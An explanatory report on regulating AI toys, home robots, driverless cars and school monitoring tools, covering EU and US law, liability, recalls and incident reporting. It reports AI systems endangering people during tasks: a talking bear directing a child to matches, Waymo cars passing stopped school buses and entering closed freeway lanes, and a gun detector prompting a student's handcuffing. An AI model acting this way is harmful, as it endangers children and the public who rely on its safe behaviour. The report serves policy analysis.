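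The talking bear Kumma shows how the first assumption can fail. Its owner could choose which language model it used, so two bears from the same production line could give different answers to the same question. A laboratory that tested one bear would have tested the fur, the battery and only one of several possible language models.

Makers shouldn't escape responsibility by calling users unpredictable. European machinery law treats any misuse resulting from "readily predictable human behaviour" as foreseeable. It is predictable that some boy will climb on a delivery robot for a dare, even if nobody can predict which boy or when.

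Type testing still works for the parts that stay the same. Intertek's *When Robots Enter the Real World* points out that a friendly-looking service robot contains a high-energy lithium battery, which could short-circuit after a bump or a spill. A laboratory can drop, soak and overcharge a few of these batteries and learn a great deal about the rest, but the resulting certificate does not cover the robot's decisions.

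### The assessment that homes lack

A robot arm often arrives at a factory without a gripper or an assigned task. Under European law, it is partly completed machinery, and its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration that covers only the arm. An integrator then adds the gripper, conveyor and guards, and assesses the finished machine on site. The integrator can then find hazards that depend on the installation, such as an arm that can reach over the fence or pallets that will pile up in front of the fire exit.

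The employer has duties too. European Directive 2009/104/EC on work equipment requires an inspection after installation if the equipment's safety depends on how it is installed. US law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Up to three organisations have examined the risks by the time the arm starts work, including two that have seen the building.

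A driverless taxi company does some of the integrator's work itself when it maps streets, chooses a service area and tests its cars there. A school district can do some of it when it buys a product. For instance, before buying a gun-detection system, it could ask for a trial in its own corridors, under their usual lighting and with objects its pupils carry, such as crisp bags. Whether it does so depends largely on who is in charge of purchasing.

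In a home, nobody has to do this work, and several laws leave households out deliberately:

- Under the EU's machinery law, people who substantially modify their own machine for their own use do not take on a manufacturer's duties.
- The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that use high-risk AI, but not on people who use it for personal purposes.
- The EU's main workplace safety directive excludes domestic servants, and OSHA does not apply US workplace safety law to people who hire someone for ordinary housework in their own home.

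As a result, a cleaner whom a family employs directly may have less protection from the family's humanoid robot than a hotel cleaner has from the hotel's delivery robot. Each exemption is sensible on its own, since parents should not have to write a hazard analysis before using a vacuum cleaner. But a humanoid can create hazards as varied as those of a small workplace, and the laws do not require anyone else to assess the home.

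*Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) reports discussions with 22 people at three university events about robots that coach people on their wellbeing. Participants wanted to know how they could tell that such a robot was safe, and asked for tests with a wide range of people. The group was small and mostly academic, so it doesn't represent buyers in general, but the researchers also cite earlier work that found a regulatory gap for robots in private homes.

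### Who could assess a home

One option is for a trained installer to visit a robot buyer's home, where they could check for a temperature-limiting valve on the bath, loose rugs, stairs, pets and small children. Britain has a similar requirement for gas boilers. Anyone paid to fit one must be on an official register and must check the boiler in place. At an assumed $300, the visit to a robot buyer would add 1.5% to the $20,000 price of the humanoid NEO.

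Having owners assess their own homes would be cheaper than sending an installer, but they might do it badly. In 2015, US road safety researchers estimated that parents misused 46% of car seats and boosters in ways that could make them less effective, although the seats came with instructions. An installer's assessment covers the home only as it is on the day of the visit, and the family may have a baby the following year.

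Another option is to sell the robot with its riskiest abilities switched off. It could fold laundry from the first day but not carry hot liquids, use knives, climb stairs or lift people until someone confirmed that the conditions for each were met. This suits toys as well, because no one will send an installer to check a $99 bear. The bear could stay on its most restrictive age setting until a parent changed it. Owners will be tempted to click through the confirmations without checking, so the maker should ask for evidence where it can, such as a photograph of the valve.

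The robot could also survey the home itself. It already has cameras and has to make a map, and it can repeat the survey every week at almost no cost. Its mistakes are the difficulty. Suppose a home contains ten relevant hazards and the robot detects each with a 90% chance, independently. The chance that it finds them all is

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35%.

Errors in the survey are also likely to be correlated with later errors. A robot that overlooks a trailing cable during the survey may well overlook it again while carrying soup. It would therefore be safer to use the survey to withhold abilities than to grant them. The robot should lock its hot-drinks mode if it finds a cot, but should still ask whether children visit if it finds none.

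For a robot that lifts people or carries boiling water, it seems worth the money to have a person inspect the home first. The robot's own surveys can then detect later changes. Intertek already offers manufacturers assessments of how robots behave in buildings, including residential ones. A manufacturer could use these to design the installer's checklist, but they don't replace an inspection of the particular home.

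### Europe's new rules for machines and AI

European law is changing in stages, and amendments in 2026 moved several of the dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Amendments to the AI Act came into force |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules start to apply |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for listed high-risk uses apply, including some in education and employment |
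| 2 August 2028 | Its requirements for high-risk AI in products apply, along with matching ones for machinery |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires makers to assess the risks of a machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse. According to its preamble, they should allow for consumers' lack of professional knowledge. Under its ergonomic principles, they must also avoid designs that require long concentration to monitor, which people do badly. Machines whose behaviour evolves must stay within a "defined task and movement space". This rule is useful for a warehouse robot, but the maker of a humanoid robot might define the task as housework and the space as the home, which would rule out very little.

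Makers can assess most machines themselves. An outside body must assess a machine when machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as detecting people so that a robot can stop. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, takes "self-evolving" to cover any behaviour learned in training, but the term could also be read more narrowly, to cover only systems that keep learning after sale. The broader reading is better for safety, because a person detector can fail dangerously whether or not it is still learning.

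Even then, the outside body has to examine only the safety system. If a home robot used a simple monitor without AI to limit its speed and force, its maker could assess the whole robot, including the large model that decides what to do, without an outside body. The rule gives makers a good reason to use simple monitors, but it also means no outsider has to check for the hazards a monitor can't measure.

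The Machinery Regulation might not cover a humanoid robot in a private home. It excludes electrical household appliances intended for domestic use because other laws cover them, and those laws generally let makers assess safety themselves. The European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive counts vacuum cleaners as household appliances but garden machines as machinery. Nobody has settled which category would include a robot that vacuums, cooks and lifts a resident. The same robot would be harder to classify as a domestic appliance in a care home, so the stricter law could apply there, where there are already trained staff, but not in private homes.

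AI in machinery was originally covered by both the AI Act and the machinery law, an overlap that Perlo and colleagues criticised as confusing in 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved most of the requirements for AI in machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says that makers should in principle no longer need two separate assessments, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

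For other products, such as toys and radio equipment, the AI Act's own requirements apply from the same date. They cover AI that is a safety component or is itself the product, if the law governing that product requires an outside assessment. The 2026 amendments clarified that AI meant only for convenience or user assistance does not perform a safety function, but that a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A robot's planning model could therefore qualify even though its maker sells it as a convenience.

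The amendments also let a maker keep selling a high-risk model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as it lawfully sold at least one unit beforehand and the design does not change significantly. This exemption suits products such as kettles, whose design determines how they behave, but not AI products.

### American self-certification

The United States requires less before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve ordinary products in advance, and no federal safety standard is specific to home robots. Makers of children's products must have them tested by an accepted laboratory and issue a certificate, but the tests cover hazards such as lead and small parts, not what a talking toy says.

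In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that each vehicle meets the federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, buys some models and tests them afterwards. European authorities instead approve a vehicle type before sale. The American standards cover parts and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none tests whether a car can drive itself well. California's permits matter because a company can truthfully certify a driverless car that drives badly.

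Under this system, Zoox certified in 2022 that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the federal standards. NHTSA doubted the claim and opened an investigation, but the public relied on Zoox's declaration for three years. In August 2025, NHTSA closed the investigation and exempted the vehicles for demonstration use, on condition that Zoox remove or cover its statements that they complied.

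Self-certification lets manufacturers sell products without waiting for a regulator, and prior approval adds little if nobody has a good test for the main hazard. Comparing road deaths in Europe and America would not show which system works better, because speeds, distances and streets differ too much. For AI products, the weakness of self-certification is that the public may encounter a fault before any independent tester does.

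### Who pays for a burn

Suppose a talking toy bear tells a five-year-old in Lyon where the matches are, and the child is burned. A company in China made the bear, an American company runs its language model, a Dutch firm imported the bear, and the parents bought it through an online marketplace.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes companies pay for harm from defective products even without proof that they were negligent. It covers products that first reach the market from 9 December 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The old rules therefore apply to a toy bear that an importer supplies to a shop in November 2026, even if a child receives it at Christmas.

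The new directive counts software as a product. In *Software providers beware*, the lawyer Kiefer explains that this applies whether the software runs on the device or on a remote server. DataGuidance's *EU* adds that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. In the Lyon example, responsibility would probably be divided.

| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Model supplier | Liable if its model was defective and made the bear defective. It can argue that the toy's design was to blame |
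| Toy maker | Liable for the whole bear, including a model it chose to connect |
| Importer | Liable as well, because the toy maker is outside the EU |
| Marketplace | Liable only in limited cases, for example if it appeared to be the seller and cannot identify a responsible company in the EU within a month |
| Parents | Not liable under the directive |

The model supplier could have a strong defence if it forbids companies to use the model for young children without extra safeguards. It can then argue that the model was fit for adults and that the toy maker put it in the wrong product. That argument would not weaken the child's claim against the toy maker. When several companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from any of them and leave the companies to divide the cost.

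The family has to prove that the bear was defective, that the child was hurt, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its intended users' needs. A bear for five-year-olds that helps them find matches should easily fail that test. Other cases will be harder to prove, so a court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the disputed point is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

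The directive allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person, or anyone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. A child isn't responsible for its parents, so on the directive's wording, the parents' carelessness in leaving matches on a low shelf would count as a third party's mistake and would not reduce what the toy maker owes the child. National law might still let the company recover some of the money from the parents.

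If a nursery had lent the bear to the child, the family might also sue the nursery, but under national negligence law. The directive is harder to apply to a robot with a human operator. It covers digital services that a product needs to perform a function, such as the bear's remote model. A person in a headset who steers NEO into a pan of boiling water doesn't fit that description well, so the family may have to rely on national rules about employers' responsibility for their staff.

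Makers also remain responsible for software they can still change. The International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* explains that even if a product has no defects when sold, its maker must keep the software safe afterwards. But a maker can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A toy company would struggle to make that argument about matches, because a consumer group found the problem by asking ordinary questions. A home robot's maker might have a stronger case after an accident involving an unusual combination of steam, a hairdryer and a misheard request.

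The directive also covers psychological harm, but only if doctors recognise it as damage to health. A family could claim if a toy caused an anxiety disorder, but not if it led a child to make fewer friends.

In the United States, families depend on state law, and courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. The judge accepted claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. If a child in Ohio were burned after following the bear's directions to the matches, the child's lawyer would have to explain whether those directions were a product defect or the expression of ideas.

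## Software updates, fleet-wide faults and recalls

Unlike the maker of a kettle, the maker of a connected robot can change how every unit behaves after the sale, and can do so overnight. This makes faults easier to correct, but one bad update can reach the whole fleet (all the units that run the same software).

### A thousand robots with the same fault

Suppose a company has 1,000 home robots in use, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, as worn motors do, the expected number of failures a day is

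1,000 × (1/10,000) = 0.1,

or one every ten days. Now suppose that the motors are perfect but the robots share a software fault, and that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of something triggering it in all of them. The expected number is still 0.1 a day, but the owners' experience is completely different.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
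| Chance of any failure on a given day | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of a whole year without a failure | Practically zero | 96% |
| Robots that fail on a bad day | Usually one | 1,000 |

A small repair team that can handle one broken robot every ten days can't help 1,000 families whose robots all fail on the same afternoon. Some of those robots may be holding a pan or a person when they fail. A spare robot of the same model wouldn't help either, because it would have the same fault.

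Shared faults also make test records weaker evidence of safety. If the 1,000 robots run for 30 days without a failure, they complete 30,000 robot-days, which by the rule of three excludes independent failure rates above 1 in 10,000 per robot-day. For a fault that affects every robot at once, the same record contains only 30 trials, so it excludes only daily chances above about 1 in 10, and adding more robots would not lower that limit.

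Most real software faults fall in between, because every unit has the fault but it appears only in certain situations, so the failures come in clusters. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A month earlier, five had driven past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on a single day.

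### When the servers or the supplier disappear

Machines with different software can still fail together if they depend on the same servers. When part of Amazon's cloud service failed on 20 October 2025, some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds couldn't turn down the heat or lower the mattress. Eight Sleep then added a way to control the bed over Bluetooth.

Cars in a fleet also share remote staff, who can be overloaded when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a junction with no working lights as a four-way stop, but some sent requests to remote agents for confirmation. Waymo said the surge of requests had caused delays and added to congestion. At Waymo's ratio of one agent for every 43 cars, if every car sent a request at once and each took 30 seconds to answer, the last car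 would wait 21 minutes.

The harm from a lost connection depends on the product. A talking toy just goes quiet. A home robot whose planning model runs on a remote server needs enough onboard software to put down a hot pan. Staff using a school monitoring tool can't tell a broken connection from a day without trouble, so the tool should send itself a test message every few minutes and warn them when one fails to arrive.

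A robot that relies on its maker's servers can stop working when the company closes. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would probably stop working for this reason. Parents had to explain this to children who had grown fond of the robot. Embodied later released software that let technically confident owners run Moxie from their own computers. A toy can also lose its AI model while its maker stays in business. OpenAI suspended the toy maker FoloToy's access to its models within a day of the PIRG report. That suspension protected children, but a bathing robot that lost its model as suddenly could leave a resident in the tub.

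Buyers of a $20,000 humanoid robot should know before they pay which functions will work without the company. The robot's protective functions should never need a server. For the other functions, the maker could deposit its server software with a third party, which would release it if the maker closed.

### How a consumer recall works

A recall is the formal correction or withdrawal of a product found unsafe after sale. For ordinary consumer products in the United States, it has four steps:

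1. **Report.** A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours. Parents, doctors and others can also file reports on the agency's website.
2. **Investigation.** The agency and the company work out how serious the hazard is and which units have it.
3. **Remedy.** The company offers a repair, a replacement or a refund.
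4. **Notice.** The company and the agency publish the recall, and the company contacts the buyers it can identify.

The CPSC issued a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, and companies recalled 26 million products, according to Feldman. Those totals measure the agency's activity, not how many dangerous products were removed from people's homes. In 2017, CPSC staff reported an average correction rate of about 65% when unsold stock was included, but only about 6% for products that consumers already had. The 6% is probably too low, because many people throw away a cheap recalled toy without telling anyone. Recalled cars are fixed more often because governments keep records of their owners, and US officials have estimated that about three-quarters get repaired.

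A remote update can fix close to 100% of affected products because owners don't have to do anything. It will still miss a toy that has been in a cupboard for a year, until a younger sibling finds it and it goes online. Owners should still be notified when an update has already fixed the fault. For example, a family that has let its robot run baths unsupervised should know that it has been running them too hot.

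A software recall may be little more than a record. In May 2025, Waymo issued a recall covering 1,212 vehicles for software that predated a November 2024 release (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). The record is still useful because it commits the company to a public description of the fault and gives the regulator something to check later.

### The school bus recall

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, the company changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, after this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path, while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The feature predated the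 release and had not caused this before.

- **22 September 2025:** Waymo's monitoring picked up the first event that it later traced to the fault. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around the front of a stopped bus, near children who were getting off.
- **17 October:** The car safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation, prompted by a media report of the Atlanta incident. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it likely that there had been others (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).
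- **5–17 November:** Waymo installed a fix across the fleet in stages.
- **20 November:** The Austin school district told Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said updates were in place (Austin ISD (2025)).
- **24 November:** An NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).
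- **10 December:** Waymo filed recall 25E-084, covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions.
- **Mid-January 2026:** Austin's count reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.
- **6 November 2026:** NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate.

The five violations after Waymo's letter are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. The January count is more worrying. Austin had been recording about 1.5 violations a week, so if the fix had no effect, it would be expected to record seven or eight more in the roughly five school weeks between the two counts. It recorded five, but even with an ineffective fix, a count that low would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

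The fix could have worked as designed without stopping the violations, because they had more than one cause. On 12 January, a remote agent wrongly told a car that the bus had no active signals, a mistake that no change to the feature for priority vehicles would have prevented. Waymo linked 12 citations to the original fault, while schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Other causes may explain some of the difference, although not every violation leads to a citation.

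NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. This does not show that the cars got worse, because the August software had been in wide use for only about two months by then, and violations after the fix had longer to accumulate in a growing fleet. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per school bus encounter, but NHTSA withheld even the total number of incidents from its filing as confidential.

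Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". Eight months without a citation is encouraging, even though that period included the summer holidays. But citations may be a poor measure of violations. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, which documented 19 violations.

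Waymo said in December 2025 that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). This may be true, since people often pass stopped school buses, but a company that can correct its cars should not let them keep making the same mistake.

Austin's schools had asked Waymo to stay away at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Yet it accepted similar limits for other faults. When its cars drove into standing water, it tightened their weather restrictions and updated their maps while it developed a permanent fix (NHTSA (2026)). Keeping the cars away from school bus routes for a few hours a day would have meant fewer rides, but it would have protected children from every cause of the violations,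 including those Waymo had not yet found.

### Why a patch is harder to check than a part

Retraining a car's learned model to handle school buses better can also change how it responds to ambulances or cyclists, because the model has no separate part for school buses. By contrast, if a car's brake hoses crack, the maker can test a stronger hose on a bench and fit it without affecting the steering.

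An update can introduce new failures even when it improves a robot's average score. Suppose the old model fails 50 of 10,000 test situations and the retrained model fails 40, a fifth fewer. The new model may have fixed 30 of the old failures and introduced 20 new ones, in situations where owners have learned to trust the robot.

Waymo's school bus fault arose in a similar way, when different and perhaps better predictions made an old feature dangerous. The freeway incidents of April and May 2026 also involved a conflict between two sensible aims. Waymo found that its cars had either failed to recognise construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It changed the priorities, improved recognition of the zones and installed the new software on every driverless car by 29 June.

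The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November. A second recall, announced the same day as the first, covered cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had fixed that fault before filing the recall.

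Showing that a patch works takes many encounters with the situation that caused the fault. To show that a car wrongly passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 school buses, a company needs 3,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, so it could gather that evidence in days during term time. A robot maker that fixed a fault involving toddlers near a full bathtub might wait months for 3,000 such encounters, and would have to stage most of them.

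A fixed rule is easier to check than the effects of retraining. With a rule such as "Do not move while the stop arm is out", engineers can test whether the car follows it whenever the detector reports a stop arm. The detector still has to recognise the arm, but engineers know that this is the part left to test.

### What a sound update process needs

Before releasing an update, a maker should run regression tests, which check that things that used to work still do. The tests should include a reconstruction of every past incident. The maker should compare the old and new versions one situation at a time, because an overall score can improve even if the update fixes 30 failures and introduces 20 new ones. A new failure that could seriously hurt someone should block the release.

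The maker should then release the update in stages. Suppose a new version makes each robot injure someone once in 1,000 days on average. If all 10,000 robots receive it at once, they will injure about ten people on the first day. If only 100 robots run it for ten days, they will cause one injury on average. The maker would still have a 37% chance of seeing no injuries and missing the fault, so it should also count near misses. If ten occur for every injury, the maker will almost certainly find the fault during the trial, perhaps before anyone gets hurt.

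The first group to receive an update has to include the situations that matter for safety. A company that tries out a driving update in July will see hardly any school buses, and one that tries out a bathing update only on young employees won't see how it works for people with numb feet.

Rollback, which means returning to the previous version, has to work even when the new software has crashed. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and many needed someone to repair them by hand. A robot should keep its last good version on board, with a small separate program that can restore it. UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates, requires that a vehicle be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state if an installation fails. An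 update can also install correctly but make the vehicle drive badly, so the maker has to decide in advance which measurements will trigger a rollback. Rolling back can also reopen security holes that the update had closed.

The maker needs a rule for when old evidence is no longer valid. A safety case can list the components each test result depends on, and a change to any of them invalidates the result until someone repeats the test or explains why the result still holds.

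| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| New language model in a home robot | How it interprets requests, including "toasty" | Tests of the valve that limits water temperature |
| New person detector | Detection rates, and every test of stopping for people | Braking distance once the brakes are on |
| New model on a toy maker's server | All conversation tests | Small-parts and battery tests |
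| New prediction method in a car | Tests of every feature that uses the predictions | Brake and airbag tests |

The last row is based on the school bus recall. A rule that cancelled evidence only for the changed component would have left the tests of the older feature in force. Evidence has to expire for everything that relies on the changed component's output. When a single model does everything from seeing to moving, any change to it cancels every test of its behaviour, so a maker that updates the model monthly needs a full set of tests it can finish in less than a month. For toy makers, another company may also change the model, so their contracts should let them stay on a fixed version until they have tested the next one.

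### Who has to report an incident

Regulators can check whether a fix worked only if they receive reports of what happens afterwards, and the reporting requirements depend on where the machine is used. The table lists the main US requirements.

| Setting | What has to be reported | What goes unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Crashes, to NHTSA: within five days for the more serious ones, monthly for others with over $1,000 of damage | Dangerous driving that ends without a crash |
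| Workplaces | Deaths within 8 hours; hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses within 24 hours. Most larger employers also log lesser injuries | Near misses, and most injuries to visitors |
| Homes and toys | Defects that could create a substantial hazard, by the company. Consumers may complain but don't have to | Injuries that nobody connects with the device, and psychological harm |
| Schools | No national requirement for AI monitoring tools | False alarms, missed threats and their effects on pupils |

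The rules for cars are the most demanding. They come from a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, and the table shows the deadlines from the version that took effect in June 2025. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency that day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026).

Crash reporting doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA's file on the Atlanta incident listed one media report and none from the manufacturer, although Waymo's monitoring had found an event on the same day. The most extensive reporting system in any of these settings therefore gave no warning of the fault. California has closed part of this gap. Since July 2026, its police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice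 on to the state.

The standard US workplace injury form has a field for the object or substance that harmed the worker, where an employer can write "mobile robot", but it has no field for the software version. An inspector who read 20 of these forms from 20 warehouses could not tell whether one update had caused all the injuries.

Journalists and volunteers fill some of the gaps. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, links each case to its sources, which most official databases don't do. But its entry *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* gives the date of the incident as 6 November 2026, the day NHTSA opened its query. The violations had happened over many months, so anyone who used the register to plot incidents against software releases would get the wrong answer.

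### A common incident report

Regulators in all four settings could use the same short form, even if each kept its own database. The table shows the form completed for the Austin school bus incident of 12 January 2026 and for the incident near Baltimore in which a gun-detection system mistook a crisp bag for a weapon.

| Field | School bus in Austin | Crisp bag near Baltimore |
|---|---|---|
| Product and exact software version | Waymo's fifth-generation system, version not published | Omnilert's gun detection, version not published |
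| People at risk | Children boarding a bus | A student outside a school |
| What the machine did | Stopped, asked for help, then passed the bus | Reported a weapon that wasn't there |
| What people did | A remote agent gave a wrong answer | Reviewers cancelled the alert, and the principal called for help |
| Connection and servers | No fault reported | No fault reported |
| Harm, including psychological harm | None reported | Police handcuffed the student at gunpoint |
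| Amount of use | School bus encounters that week, not published | Alerts reviewed that year, not published |
| Earlier fix for the same problem | Yes, completed two months before | None reported |

The software version matters most for finding shared faults, because it lets a regulator group incidents from different cities. For a toy, the record should include the version of the remote model it uses. From January 2027, Europe's Machinery Regulation will require machines to log each version of safety software that makers install after sale, and to keep that entry for five years after the upload. Knowing how much a product was used lets the regulator calculate an incident rate, which nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can do for incidents involving school buses.

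Reports should leave out names, and only investigators should have access to a child's conversation with a toy. Reports should also include near misses, but companies will be reluctant to volunteer them if each one could lead to a fine. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules. Pilots who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty if the violation was unintentional and involved no accident or crime. A similar body could take near-miss reports from robot makers, care homes and schools, while injuries and repeated violations still went to the regulator.
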